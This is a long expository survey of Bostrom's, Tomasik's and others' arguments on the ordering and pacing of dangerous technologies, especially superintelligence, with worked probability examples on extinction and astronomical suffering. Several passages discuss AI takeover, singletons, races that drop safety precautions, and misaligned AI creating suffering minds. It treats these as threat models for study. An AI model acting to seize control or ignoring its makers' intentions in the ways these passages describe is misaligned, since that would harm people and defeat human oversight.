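The conjecture is hard to test. People flew paper hot-air lanterns before the year 200, but nobody went up in a balloon until 1783. Wheeled luggage dates from the 1970s. In the ancient Americas, people made wheeled toys but apparently didn't use wheels to move heavy loads, perhaps because they lacked suitable animals to pull carts. These cases show that a feasible technology can go undeveloped for centuries, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to delay one. But we mostly notice the technologies that eventually arrived, so these cases can't show that one could stay undeveloped forever.

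If the conjecture is false and humanity could avoid some dangerous technologies for good, slowing them down is worth more than Bostrom thought. Any delay gives people time to prepare, but if the technology is avoidable, they might also find a safer substitute or lose interest, so that the danger never comes. It would also be riskier to hurry a dangerous technology on the grounds that we'll have to face it at some point anyway, as Bostrom had argued for superintelligence in 2002, because hurrying an avoidable technology would create a danger that nobody had to face.

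The best candidates for avoidance are probably technologies that are hard to build, easy to detect and not very profitable. Superintelligence would be extremely profitable if it worked, so it is a poor candidate by that measure.

Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns what people will be able to do, not what they will do. Humanity could learn how to create digital minds that suffer but never create them in large numbers, which would be a success for someone trying to prevent astronomical suffering.

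### State risks and step risks

Whether going faster helps depends on the kind of danger. Bostrom distinguished state risks, which grow with the time spent in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which come with a particular transition. A soldier with his head above the parapet faces a state risk, because each extra minute gives a sniper another chance to shoot him. Asteroids are a state risk for humanity, and so is nuclear war, as long as no world authority can prevent it.

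Crossing a minefield is a step risk. Running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Bostrom thought creating superintelligence might also be a step risk if an AI went very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The danger would depend on what people had done to prepare, and might depend little on whether the change took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

He then imagined a lever that changes how fast technology and political systems develop while leaving the pace of daily life alone. State risks are a reason to speed up if there is a safer era to reach, but step risks are a reason to slow down if people use the extra time to prepare. Bostrom thought the state risk in 2014 was fairly low, and that an existential catastrophe within ten years would be very unlikely if technology stayed at that level. A ten-year delay would therefore add little risk, and it might make later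 steps much safer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that creating superintelligence now carries a 20 percent risk, that ten years of preparation would cut this to 15 percent, and that each year of waiting carries a 0.1 percent risk from other causes. Waiting ten years gives a total risk of about 15.8 percent, which is better than 20 percent. Waiting would stop being worthwhile if the annual risk were above about 0.6 percent.

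Some technologies carry both kinds of risk. The first laboratory to build a self-replicating machine might have an accident, which is a step risk. If many countries then had such machines as weapons, they would all face a state risk. The timing of a delay therefore matters, because waiting ten years may be quite safe before nanotechnology arrives but may not be afterwards.

### Which technology should come first

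Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could prevent most natural disasters, would make fewer mistakes than humans, and could end wars and arms races if it became a singleton. As in 2002, he also thought that superintelligence could deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology could not do the same for superintelligence. So humanity would face both dangers if nanotechnology came first, but only the danger from superintelligence otherwise.

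Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10 percent step risk and superintelligence 20 percent, and that a superintelligence that goes well removes the risk from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, there is a 10 percent chance of disaster, and in the remaining 90 percent of cases humanity still faces the risk from superintelligence. The total is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28 percent.

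So it is better to get the more dangerous technology first if superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. But if nanotechnology came first, people might have more time to make superintelligence safe. The two orders are equally safe when 0.10 + 0.90 × r = 0.20, where r is the risk from superintelligence after that extra time. This gives r ≈ 0.111, so getting nanotechnology first is safer only if the extra time cuts the risk from superintelligence below about 11.1 percent.

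| Which comes first | Risk from nanotechnology | Risk from superintelligence | Total risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Superintelligence | Removed | 20% | 20% |
| Nanotechnology, no benefit from extra time | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Nanotechnology, some benefit | 10% | 15% | 23.5% |
| Nanotechnology, break-even | 10% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Nanotechnology, large benefit | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |

The result depends heavily on the size of the smaller risk. If nanotechnology carried only a 2 percent risk, developing it first would be better if the extra preparation cut the risk from superintelligence from 20 percent to about 18.4 percent. If nanotechnology also carried a 20 percent risk, no amount of extra preparation could make it better to develop nanotechnology first. This fits Bostrom's remark that slowing superintelligence is especially plausible if it is much more dangerous than other technologies.

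The comparison also depends on whether the danger from nanotechnology ends once people have developed it. If nanotechnology carried a continuing risk of 1 percent a year, the total risk over ten years of waiting for a safer superintelligence would be 9.6 percent, close to the figure in the example. Over thirty years it would be 26 percent, which is worse than the original 20 percent even if the superintelligence were then perfectly safe. Delaying both technologies and still developing superintelligence first would be better.

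The calculation also assumes that both technologies will arrive. If humanity had a 50 percent chance of never building superintelligence after getting nanotechnology, developing nanotechnology first would carry a total risk of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 19 percent, slightly less than developing superintelligence first. This figure leaves out the other dangers that a superintelligence might have prevented.

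#### Why Bostrom changed his mind about timing

Bostrom gave two main reasons to think that superintelligence would be safer if it arrived later. The first was that more time could help a lot with the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence does what its creators intend. People had only recently recognized this problem, and most of the best ideas about it were less than about ten years old. The second was that humanity might improve in the meantime. Violence and cruelty had declined over the long run, and countries might get better at cooperating. He admitted that this second reason is only as strong as one's optimism about such trends.

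In a note, he also mentioned an argument for developing nanotechnology before superintelligence. Facing an easier challenge first might force humanity to build better institutions, which would help it with superintelligence later. He didn't think this could be settled in general, because it depends on the technology. Nanotechnology, for example, could make computers much more powerful and so bring superintelligence closer.

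Extra time is useful only if people spend it on safety, and a race could prevent this. Bostrom described a model in which several teams compete to build superintelligence and taking precautions slows a team down. If the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins. Each team therefore ends up taking none, and another ten years of racing would not lower the risk.

All this made superintelligence a much less obvious candidate for acceleration than it had been in 2002. Bostrom still saw a case for developing it before nanotechnology, but he no longer thought that developing it sooner was better in itself.

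#### The same calculation for suffering

Someone worried about suffering would count the two dangers separately, because runaway replicators would probably just kill everyone, while a superintelligence that went wrong might also create vast numbers of suffering minds. The chance of a superintelligence going wrong is 20 percent if it comes first, but 18 percent (0.90 × 0.20) if nanotechnology comes first, because there is a 10 percent chance that nanotechnology kills everyone before superintelligence is built.

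So someone who cared only about that outcome would prefer nanotechnology first, even though the total risk would be 28 percent instead of 20. This is a disturbing reason to prefer it, and the gain is only two percentage points. Cutting superintelligence risk from 20 to 15 percent would do more on either view, as long as the measures that make extinction less likely also make suffering less likely.

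### Smarter people and faster computers

In 2002 Bostrom wanted to pursue both intelligence enhancement and information technology as vigorously as possible. By 2014 he was more cautious about intelligence enhancement and mostly opposed speeding up computer hardware.

Cognitive enhancement would speed up work on the control problem, but it would also speed up work on superintelligence. If both sped up equally, researchers would know no more about control when superintelligence arrived than they would have without enhancement. Bostrom thought enhancement would probably help on balance, because the control problem seemed to depend on unusual insight, while building AI would depend more on trial and error. He also thought smarter people would be more likely to recognize the problem. Muehlhauser expected enhancement to be bad, and pointed out that being smarter isn't the same as being more rational.

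Bostrom's argument is weaker if work on the control problem also needs a lot of trial and error, because the number of years available then matters more and intelligence can't fully replace them. He accepted this for other dangers. Suppose a future weapon would give every war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Humanity might need many decades to learn to live without war, and if smarter people didn't learn this any faster, cognitive enhancement would only bring the weapon sooner.

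Faster hardware makes superintelligence arrive sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom also thought it could make the arrival itself more dangerous. With enough computing power, programmers can find solutions by brute force without understanding how they work, and the resulting systems may be harder to control. There could also be a "hardware overhang", where computers are already much more powerful than the right software needs by the time someone writes it. The AI could then improve very quickly, leaving little time to correct mistakes. Faster hardware would also make it easier for small groups to compete, which is bad if large projects are more careful.

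The main argument for faster hardware is that a sudden transition is more likely to produce a singleton, which could prevent conflict afterwards. Faster hardware might also be good if other existential risks were very high. Bostrom tentatively concluded that it was undesirable, though he doubted that anyone could do much about it because companies were already investing so much money. He still thought it was worth knowing whether a development is good or bad, in case someone later finds a way to influence it.

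### Technology couplings

Sometimes one technology can't be sped up without also speeding up another, because developing the first reliably leads to the second. Bostrom called this a technology coupling. The second technology is either a necessary step toward the first or an obvious next step after it.

His main example was whole brain emulation, or uploading. An emulation might be safer than an AI written from scratch because it could have human motives and we know more about how human minds work. Someone who finds the control problem hopeless might therefore want to speed up emulation. An important later objection was that emulations might also suffer.

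But trying to emulate the brain would teach scientists a lot about how it works. They might use this to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Bostrom thought this could be the worst option, because programmers could copy parts of the brain without understanding them, and the result wouldn't have human motives by default. If that happened, people who had pursued emulation as the best option would have done better to aim for ordinary AI.

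Suppose that ordinary AI carries a 20 percent risk, emulation 15 percent and neuromorphic AI 35 percent. If a push for emulation succeeds with probability p and otherwise produces neuromorphic AI, the risk is 0.15p + 0.35(1 − p). This is below 20 percent only if p is above 75 percent. So even if emulation is clearly safer than ordinary AI, promoting it is a bad idea unless the push is quite likely to succeed.

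The 15 percent would also have to cover what happens after emulation. Bostrom expected AI to eventually become more powerful than emulations, so humanity would face a second transition. Emulations could make that transition safer. If they ran 100,000 times faster than humans and had a six-month lead over their competitors, they could spend the equivalent of 50,000 years on the control problem. But they might be selfish or cruel, as humans can be, and nobody knows how a person would behave after becoming far more intelligent and getting a chance to take over the world.

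An attempt to change which technology arrives first can succeed only if the two would otherwise arrive at about the same time. Speeding up emulation, for example, changes the order only if AI would otherwise arrive slightly earlier. If emulation would come first anyway, speeding it up just leaves less time to prepare. If AI is far ahead, speeding up emulation does little, except perhaps help people build neuromorphic AI. Bostrom thought that promoting emulation made sense only for someone who was very pessimistic about controlling AI, not too worried about neuromorphic AI or the second transition, and convinced that emulation and AI would otherwise arrive close together.

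A coupling between two technologies doesn't always rule out accelerating one of them, because some parts of it may be less tightly linked to the other. Bostrom suggested that anyone who did want to promote brain emulation should probably fund brain scanning rather than computer models of neurons, since scanning would help AI less.

### Second-guessing

So far the arguments for going slowly have been that a technology is dangerous and people need time to prepare. Bostrom described a way to start from the same two claims and conclude that people should start developing the technology immediately. He found an example in Drexler's writing on nanotechnology, and Drexler confirmed that he had reasoned this way:

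1. The technology is very dangerous, and reducing the danger will take a long period of serious preparation.
2. People will prepare seriously only when much of society takes the technology seriously.
3. Society will take it seriously only when a large research effort is under way.
4. An effort that starts earlier will take longer to succeed, because it has less existing technology to build on.
5. So starting earlier gives people more time to prepare.

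For example, suppose research starting today would take thirty years, while research starting ten years from now would take only twenty-five, because other fields will have advanced. If preparation starts when the research does, starting now gives people thirty years to prepare instead of twenty-five, but the technology arrives in year 30 instead of year 35. If people could be persuaded to start preparing today without the research, waiting would give them thirty-five years. The argument therefore depends on the claim that nothing except a large research effort will get people to prepare.

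The argument is also easy to reverse. A large research effort might create companies and government agencies that profit from the technology and oppose limits on it. In that case, starting early would make preparation harder, and people should wait. The conclusion depends on a guess about how the public and the industry will react.

Bostrom mentioned a related argument that we should welcome small disasters because they frighten people into preventing big ones. He pointed out that the same reasoning could also lead us to hope to avoid small disasters, because they might make people just careful enough to prevent the medium-sized ones that would frighten them enough to prevent big ones.

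He called these second-guessing arguments, because they treat other people as irrational and try to exploit their biases instead of reasoning with them honestly. He didn't endorse them. Bostrom thought one could sometimes predict the first few effects of the public's reaction and treat the rest as random, even though predicting it over several decades might seem impossible. He objected more strongly on moral grounds. If everyone tries to outwit everyone else, it becomes harder to find out what people really think, or to be believed when telling the truth. Anyone trying to put technologies in the right order needs honest opinions about which ones are dangerous, and second-guessing gives experts a reason to withhold them.

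## The idea applied to suffering, 2013 to 2016

Brian Tomasik argued for slower AI in 2013, a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but his concern was suffering rather than risk. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, last revised in 2015, he wanted differential intellectual progress to put knowledge that reduces suffering ahead of knowledge that increases it.

If an AI does exactly what its makers want, they have solved Bostrom's control problem. But Tomasik would still regard the result as a disaster if the makers don't mind running billions of minds in pain.

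### What builders leave out when they hurry

An advanced AI might run scientific simulations so detailed that the simulated creatures feel pain. It might also contain what Tomasik calls suffering subroutines, parts of a larger program that suffer as they run. Both could happen without anyone intending them. To prevent this suffering, builders would have to find out which computations suffer and replace them with others, which might be slower or more expensive. Teams that do this may lose to those that don't, as in Bostrom's model of a race.

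Tomasik also thought that a race makes it harder for people with different values to reach a deal. Each team is under pressure to build something that can win, even if it is much worse than what the team ideally wants, and has no time to consider what others want. A slower world would leave time to negotiate, which he called positive-sum, meaning that all sides can expect to gain.

He thought war was the most likely cause of such a race. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), he pointed out that countries had usually developed nuclear weapons because of international conflict. The United States did so during the Second World War, India after its conflict with China, and Pakistan after its war with India in 1971. He had little evidence to go on, but guessed that a future shaped by an AI race could contain 10 to 1,000 percent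 more suffering than one in which people proceeded slowly and carefully.

A company that doesn't believe software can suffer won't add safeguards, however much time it has. So Tomasik also wanted to change what people think about before they build AI.

### Social science before technology

Tomasik wanted many more people to ask which futures we should avoid, how much of the future anyone can still change, and which institutions help people cooperate. As a rule of thumb, he thought speeding up technology may do more harm than good, while speeding up social science is generally good. He expected the humanities and pure natural sciences to help too, but less for the same effort.

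He was unsure about the many activities that speed up both technology and wisdom, such as education and popular science. Popular science helps the public prepare for new discoveries but also attracts people into the fields that make them. He guessed that popularizing mathematics, physics and ecology was good on balance, and that popularizing computer science and neuroscience was less clearly good. Better forecasting could help governments respond to AI, but armies could use it as well.

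He made modest claims for all this. He thought a dollar probably did more good at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works directly on the risks of AI, though he doubted the gap was vast. His advice was mostly about the side effects of ordinary choices. If a cousin were choosing between electrical engineering and a combination of physics and philosophy, these arguments would slightly favour the combination, but they wouldn't settle the matter, because a particular job can differ greatly from the average job in its field.

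Social science can also do harm, because research on how people form beliefs is as useful to propagandists as to teachers. Tomasik accepted that many advances in every category are very bad.

He also considered the objection that this is naive because economic competition and power politics drive the future. He replied that ideas sometimes matter enormously, and that the founders of the major religions changed history in ways that weren't inevitable. But for each founder there were many preachers whom nobody remembers, and the founders could hardly have predicted what their followers would do a thousand years later. The example shows that ideas can change the future, but not that anyone can choose how they change it.

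### Economic growth

Economic growth is a hard case because it advances both technology and wisdom. It can increase trade, promote democracy and give people time to think about the long term, but it also brings powerful technology closer. Tomasik thought the benefits come mainly from being rich, not from getting rich quickly, a distinction Christiano also drew. The important measure is therefore how much wiser the world becomes per unit of economic output.

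If, for example, AI arrives when the world economy is four times its present size, it will arrive in about 70 years at 2 percent growth and about 35 years at 4 percent. The faster-growing world has half as long to improve its institutions, so it will be better prepared only if faster growth makes them improve more than twice as fast. Tomasik imagined people in the Middle Ages advancing rapidly to the verge of building AI. He thought they would have become wiser along the way, but not as wise as people became over the centuries that actually followed.

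The answer can change if AI's arrival depends on cumulative production. If the world now produces $100 trillion a year and AI arrives once it has produced another $5,000 trillion, that takes 50 years with no growth and 31 years with 3 percent annual growth. If people became wiser only when the economy grew, the growing world would be better prepared despite having less time. Tomasik mentioned this possibility but called its assumption obviously unrealistic.

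Stagnation could also cause conflict, because without economic growth one group's gain is more often another's loss. A commenter whom Tomasik quoted pointed out that research is such a small part of the world economy that a cold war could slow growth and still greatly speed up military technology. But growth also lets more countries afford to join an arms race. A government short of money might agree to disarm, or it might spend less on safety.

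Tomasik left open whether faster growth is good. Even if it is, he doubted that promoting it was the best use of anyone's effort, because so many politicians and companies already promote it.

### When only careful people slow down

Tomasik warned against "selective reflectiveness", in which most of society slows down to think while the people racing for breakthroughs carry on. This could be worse than nobody slowing down, because the careful people would be less likely to win.

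In a hypothetical race between two equally matched AI developers, the chance of vast suffering is 2 percent if the careful one wins and 10 percent if the careless one wins, so the overall risk is 6 percent. If the careful developer slows down and its chance of winning falls from 50 to 25 percent, the risk rises to 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10, or 8 percent. Even if the extra time made its AI perfectly safe, the risk would be 7.5 percent. Slowing down alone would reduce the risk only if the careful developer kept more than a 40 percent chance of winning. If both developers slowed down equally and halved their risks, the overall risk would fall to 3 percent.

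Tomasik applied this to the United States and China. He thought it could be slightly worse for China to control the future, because China cared less about animal welfare and had a more authoritarian government. But he guessed that this difference mattered very little compared with the speed of technological development worldwide, because most civilian technology crosses borders and China could catch up in humane concern within a few decades. He thought the United States tended to set the pace in military technology, so an American slowdown in that field would reduce the pressure on other countries.

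These replies work best for a gradual slowdown over many years. They are less convincing for the kind of race Tomasik feared most, a close one in which the first country to build AI takes control of the world, because the loser would not have decades to catch up.

### Bostrom's grid and the corner he left empty

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gave a fuller account of why preventing existential risk should come first. His 2002 paper had sorted risks on a small grid by how many people they affect and how badly. The new grid had five levels of scope: personal, local, global, trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). It had three levels of severity: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing.

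Bostrom added a level to each axis, in brackets. He put "hellish" beyond "crushing", for states much worse than death or not existing, such as horrible incurable diseases. The level beyond "pan-generational" was "cosmic", for disasters that would also stop intelligent life from arising anywhere else in the part of the universe we could affect. He said in a note that he would not explore these possibilities in the paper.

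Astronomical suffering belongs in the hellish column of Bostrom's table, which he left empty. It doesn't have to be cosmic in his sense, because he defined cosmic scope by the destruction of potential, not the number of victims. For example, a civilisation could cause suffering throughout a galaxy without preventing new life elsewhere.

He could leave the column empty because he assumed, for simplicity, that people's lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up. On this assumption, if Earth could support 10^16 more human lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^8 lives in expectation. Someone who expected these lives to be bad on the whole could use the same calculation to get an equally large loss.

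Bostrom again recommended maxipok, his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. A future with vast suffering might count as a success under this rule if it also contained far more happiness.

He didn't claim that maxipok was always right. He wrote that some extinction scenarios "may, according to some theories of value, be relatively benign", and that an existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. In another note he suggested that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, in the fairly unlikely case that it decided to use them after long and careful thought. He wanted people to become much wiser first, so that they wouldn't use them by mistake.

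### Why suffering risks might deserve their own priority

In 2016 Althaus and Gloor argued that people should treat these worst outcomes as a separate priority. They compared reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets. Each ticket gives humanity another chance at a long future, which could be a utopia, a mixture of great happiness and serious suffering, or something much worse than anything so far. The more weight a person gives to suffering, the less attractive the lottery becomes. They advised people with suffering-focused values to put less effort into reducing extinction risk and more into preventing the worst futures.

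They thought people underestimate how bad those prizes could be. An AI indifferent to suffering might create minds that suffer whenever this was even slightly useful, for example as workers or in simulations of Earth's history. People might also threaten to cause suffering to extort opponents who care about it.

Each scenario may be unlikely, but there are many of them. If there were ten independent scenarios, each with a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent. But the scenarios probably aren't independent, since several depend on an indifferent AI taking over, and it is easy to lengthen a list of things that might go wrong. There are also ways an indifferent AI might create happy minds by accident. Althaus and Gloor admitted this, but replied that people who give suffering even somewhat more weight than happiness would probably still expect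 the bad accidents to outweigh the good ones.

They suspected that psychological biases make the problem worse. People are prone to wishful thinking, and thinking about vast suffering is demoralising. Preventing extinction also appeals to self-interest because it protects one's own life and family, while the victims of astronomical suffering might be distant and strange. Even if these biases are real, we can't infer the true probabilities from them.

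The practical case was that reducing these risks might be easier and more neglected than it seems. To create a wonderful future, people have to get many things right, but they can avoid the worst futures by preventing a few kinds of disaster. This reasoning also favours preventing extinction, since that too means avoiding disasters. The claim about neglect is stronger. Althaus and Gloor wrote that the Center on Long-Term Risk was the only organisation focused mainly on suffering risks, so many of the cheapest and most useful projects were probably still available.

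### How a protective technology can increase suffering

A technology that reduces the risk of extinction can also increase the risk of vast suffering, even if it harms nobody directly. In an illustrative case, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving without the technology, and 5 percent of the surviving futures contain vast suffering. The risk of vast suffering is therefore 0.80 × 0.05, or 4 percent. If the technology raises the chance of survival to 90 percent and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5 percent.

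The technology lowers this risk only if it also reduces the share of surviving futures with vast suffering. If q is that share, the two risks are equal when 0.90 × q = 0.04, or q ≈ 4.4 percent, so the technology has to cut the share by more than a ninth.

| Illustrative case | Chance of survival | Surviving futures with vast suffering | Overall risk of vast suffering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No technology | 80% | 5% | 4.0% |
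| Technology only improves survival | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Break-even | 90% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Technology also improves the future | 90% | 4% | 3.6% |
| Technology makes the future worse | 90% | 6% | 5.4% |

Maxipok favours the technology in the second row because it raises the chance of surviving without vast suffering from 76 to 85.5 percent, a gain of 9.5 percentage points. The risk of vast suffering rises by only half a point. A classical utilitarian would probably also approve. If extinction counts as zero and a good future as +1, the technology is worth having if a future with vast suffering is less than 19 times as bad as a good future is good (9.5 ÷ 0.5). This calculation assumes that happiness can outweigh suffering. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for such suffering has to reject the technology.

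The figure of 19 depends entirely on the assumption that 5 percent of surviving futures are terrible, and nobody knows the true share. At 1 percent the figure would be 99, and at 20 percent it would be 4.

The calculation also assumes that extinction leaves nobody behind to cause or experience vast suffering. This is least plausible when an AI causes the extinction. If every extinction in the example is an AI takeover, and 10 percent of takeovers produce vast suffering, the total risk without the technology is 6 percent, with 4 percent from surviving futures and 2 percent from takeovers. If the technology halves the chance of a takeover, the risk from surviving futures rises to 4.5 percent, but the risk from takeovers falls to 1 percent, so the total falls to 5.5 percent. In this case, preventing extinction also reduces the risk of vast suffering. Tomasik made the same exception, because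 he expected most AIs that wiped out humanity to settle space and spread suffering there.

### Disaster shelters

Disaster shelters would keep a small group of people alive through a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone else, so they could rebuild civilisation. Tomasik thought suffering reducers should probably oppose them. Shelters make humanity more likely to eventually settle space, and he saw no reason to expect them to make people's values more humane.

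Shelters are a particularly difficult case because they mostly affect futures in which everyone would otherwise have died. They do little for the other 80 percent of futures in the example, which still contribute 4 percentage points to the overall risk of vast suffering. The extra 10 percent of futures can only add to that risk. If 5 percent of the rebuilt civilisations cause vast suffering, the total rises to 4.5 percent. If the share is 8 percent because the survivors develop crueller values, as Althaus and Gloor feared, the total is 4.8 percent. Even if the share is only 1 percent, the total is 4.1 percent.

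So the argument against shelters doesn't depend on Althaus and Gloor's doubtful claim that rebuilding makes people worse. It would also hold if humanity would eventually recover from any catastrophe short of extinction with its long-run prospects relatively unchanged, a view that the charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) associated with some people who focus on the very long term.

Shelters help only in disasters severe enough to kill everyone outside but not the people inside, so ten percentage points is a very generous estimate of how much they raise the chance of survival. If they raised it by a tenth of a point, the risk of vast suffering would rise by about 0.005 points. A campaign against shelters could easily do more harm than that by making enemies of people who might otherwise help with safeguards.

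In his essay on catastrophes, Tomasik also suggested that shelters could make disasters more likely, because people who expect to survive may be less careful. He allowed that a recovery measure might be worth supporting if it greatly helped to keep society stable after a smaller disaster. Unlike ordinary shelters, such a measure would improve futures in which humanity was going to survive anyway.

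#### Preventing the catastrophe instead

Tomasik originally treated preventing catastrophes differently from recovering from them. In 2013 he thought that even someone who cared only about reducing suffering might want to prevent pandemics and nuclear wars, because most catastrophes would leave survivors in a poorer, more frightened and more warlike world, which might then race to build AI.

His argument depends on how often such catastrophes end in extinction. Suppose that a fraction x of catastrophes kill everyone, and that a future after a survivable catastrophe contains, on average, m times as much suffering as a future without a catastrophe. Preventing a catastrophe reduces expected suffering if (1 − x) × m is greater than 1. If survivable catastrophes increase future suffering by 50 percent, prevention helps if fewer than a third of catastrophes cause extinction. If they increase it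 by only 10 percent, the limit is about 9 percent.

A 2008 survey that Tomasik cited gives a rough idea of how often such catastrophes would cause extinction. The median respondent put the chance of an engineered pandemic killing over a billion people at 10 percent, and of one causing extinction at 2 percent, which suggests that about one in five such pandemics would kill everyone. The ratio is about one in ten for nuclear war and one in a hundred for natural pandemics. These were informal guesses by a group that may not have been representative, and dividing one median by another is crude. If catastrophes that humanity survives make the future 50 percent worse, preventing any of the three reduces suffering. If they make it 10 percent worse, only preventing natural pandemics clearly does.

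In July 2015 Tomasik added a note that he was less hopeful about his argument, because some disasters, such as malicious biotechnology, seemed too likely to cause extinction rather than just chaos. He no longer supported efforts to reduce extinction risks from sources other than AI. But in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he wrote that people should never support catastrophes, even if they believed one would reduce suffering in the long run. Many others care deeply about preventing catastrophes, and he thought working against those people would be unwise and ineffective.

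### Can survivors correct their mistakes?

Another of Bostrom's reasons to value survival was that we may be badly confused about what is good, so we should keep our options open until our descendants know more. If they decide that settling space would cause too much suffering, they can stay at home, a choice that extinction would rule out.

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, by Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), defends reducing extinction risk but calls the option value argument weak. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* gives the main difficulty in its title. If humanity is on course to cause astronomical suffering, things have already gone wrong, and whoever is in charge, such as a cruel dictator, may not use the remaining options to prevent it.

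In the worked example, better-informed descendants would lower the 5 percent, perhaps by a lot. But the 5 percent is meant to include only the futures that nobody corrects, and as long as it is above zero, a higher chance of survival still means a higher risk of astronomical suffering. Correcting mistakes can reverse this only if survivors also prevent suffering that would have happened without them.

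If only humans died out, wild animals would go on suffering without the help that humans might one day give them. Another intelligent species might also evolve and settle space, and it could be less compassionate than we are. Tomasik put the chance of another species doing this at about 10 percent. If human survival carried a 5 percent risk of vast suffering, as in the example, extinction would carry a higher risk only if more than half of these successor civilisations caused such suffering, which is ten times the rate assumed for humanity. Tomasik thought a successor would probably be somewhat worse than humanity, but he didn't suggest a difference close to tenfold.

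#### People alive today and uncertainty about values

Extinction would also kill everyone alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that this would have meant 7.6 billion premature deaths at the time of writing, which is terrible even if creating happy people has no value. This is a strong reason to prevent pandemics and wars, but a much weaker reason to build shelters, because nearly everyone outside them would still die.

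People who are unsure how much suffering matters might average over the possibilities, but this gives strange results. Someone who is 90 percent confident that a terrible future is only as bad as a good future is good, and 10 percent confident that it is 1,000 times as bad, gets an average of about 101. This is well above the threshold of 19, so the person would decide against the technology because of a view they mostly reject.

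Althaus and Gloor preferred a moral parliament, in which each moral view gets votes in proportion to how plausible a person finds it. They expected suffering reduction to get many votes, and therefore substantial resources, without controlling every decision. They added that uncertainty should lead people who care strongly about suffering to welcome some efforts to keep humanity alive.

### Cooperation between people with different values

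A parliament inside one person's head resembles a deal between different people. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) explains why such deals can be better than fighting. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning control of the future. Each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the expected value of fighting is 50 for each side.

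They could instead agree to remove the suffering animals that the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, and to keep some of every species. Both sides could gain from this deal because they care most about different things. Tomasik supposed that each might value it at 60, so each would get 60 for certain instead of 50 on average.

People who want to settle space and people who fear the suffering it might cause could make a similar deal. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Tomasik wrote that space settlement would more likely increase suffering than reduce it, but proposed letting others pursue it in exchange for stronger safety measures. The earlier table shows how both sides could gain. If suffering reducers accept a technology that raises the chance of survival to 90 percent, and its supporters help cut the share of surviving futures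 that are terrible from 5 to 4 percent, the risk of vast suffering falls from 4 to 3.6 percent.

Such deals have limits. Tomasik acknowledged that they depend on power, so a small movement can't expect much in return for cooperating. Some agents would also rather gamble. If someone thinks a brain twice as large is four times as valuable, then half the universe is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it, and they prefer a 50 percent chance of everything to a guaranteed half. Somebody also has to enforce the deal. Settlers could promise safeguards today and drop them a century later, when the people who asked for them are dead. Markets and courts enforce deals in peaceful societies, but no court has authority over a race to build AI.

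#### More resources don't always mean better outcomes

In his essay on differential progress, Tomasik qualified his own optimism. Wisdom makes everyone better able to get what they want, but when people want opposite things, one side's success can make the other worse off. Tomasik imagined two Stone Age tribes, one that wants to leave the Earth untouched and one that wants to develop it. If neither tribe learns anything, the first gets its way by default. If both become wiser, development becomes possible, and the first tribe may lose even if it gained more wisdom than the second. But the first tribe may also do better, because wiser tribes could agree on limited development instead of going to war.

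His second example is also about shelters. Suppose that ten people work for shelters and one works against them, and that opposing efforts cancel one for one, leaving a net effort of nine. Education then makes a hundred times as many people care about the issue, so 1,000 people work for shelters and 100 against, a net effort of 900. The suffering reducers are still the same share of the people involved, but net support for shelters has grown a hundredfold.

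Tomasik expected cases like this to be rare, because he thought most of what wiser people do both increases happiness and reduces suffering. He advised suffering reducers to watch for exceptions.

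## Which technologies suffering reducers would speed up or delay, from 2017

Tomasik wanted AI to arrive later so that people would have more time to prepare, but delaying AI leaves open what they should build in the meantime and what they should put off. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argued in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could fill space with suffering minds, while one with the right goals could stop anyone else from doing so.

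### Aligning AI with human values

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Sotala and Gloor recommended it because most people would hate a future full of suffering, so an AI that shares their values should avoid creating one. If the AI also became a singleton, it could prevent suffering that competition and cruelty would otherwise cause.

Nearly everyone might be better off if every country halved its army and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has a reason to go first. Similarly, firms could get stuck using miserable digital workers even if no one liked the result. Cruelty could also grow with technology. A player of today's computer games may kill thousands of simulated opponents, which is harmless because they feel nothing. If future characters could suffer, the victims of a popular game might far outnumber its players.

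An AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to stop any of this, and might create suffering workers of its own, with little reason to make them happy. Sotala and Gloor drew on a psychological theory that negative emotions push an animal towards a particular response, as fear makes it want to escape. In this theory, joy encourages play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed might not want them to develop on their own, so it might give them fear and pain but no joy. This is speculative, because the theory describes evolved animals, and a designer starting from scratch might find a way to guide behaviour without feelings.

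Ben West was more hopeful, arguing that people are usually lazy, not evil. They keep animals in factory farms because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, so they would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Machines reduced the demand for slaves in much the same way. But this is reassuring only if the cheapest future methods are painless, and nobody knows whether they will be.

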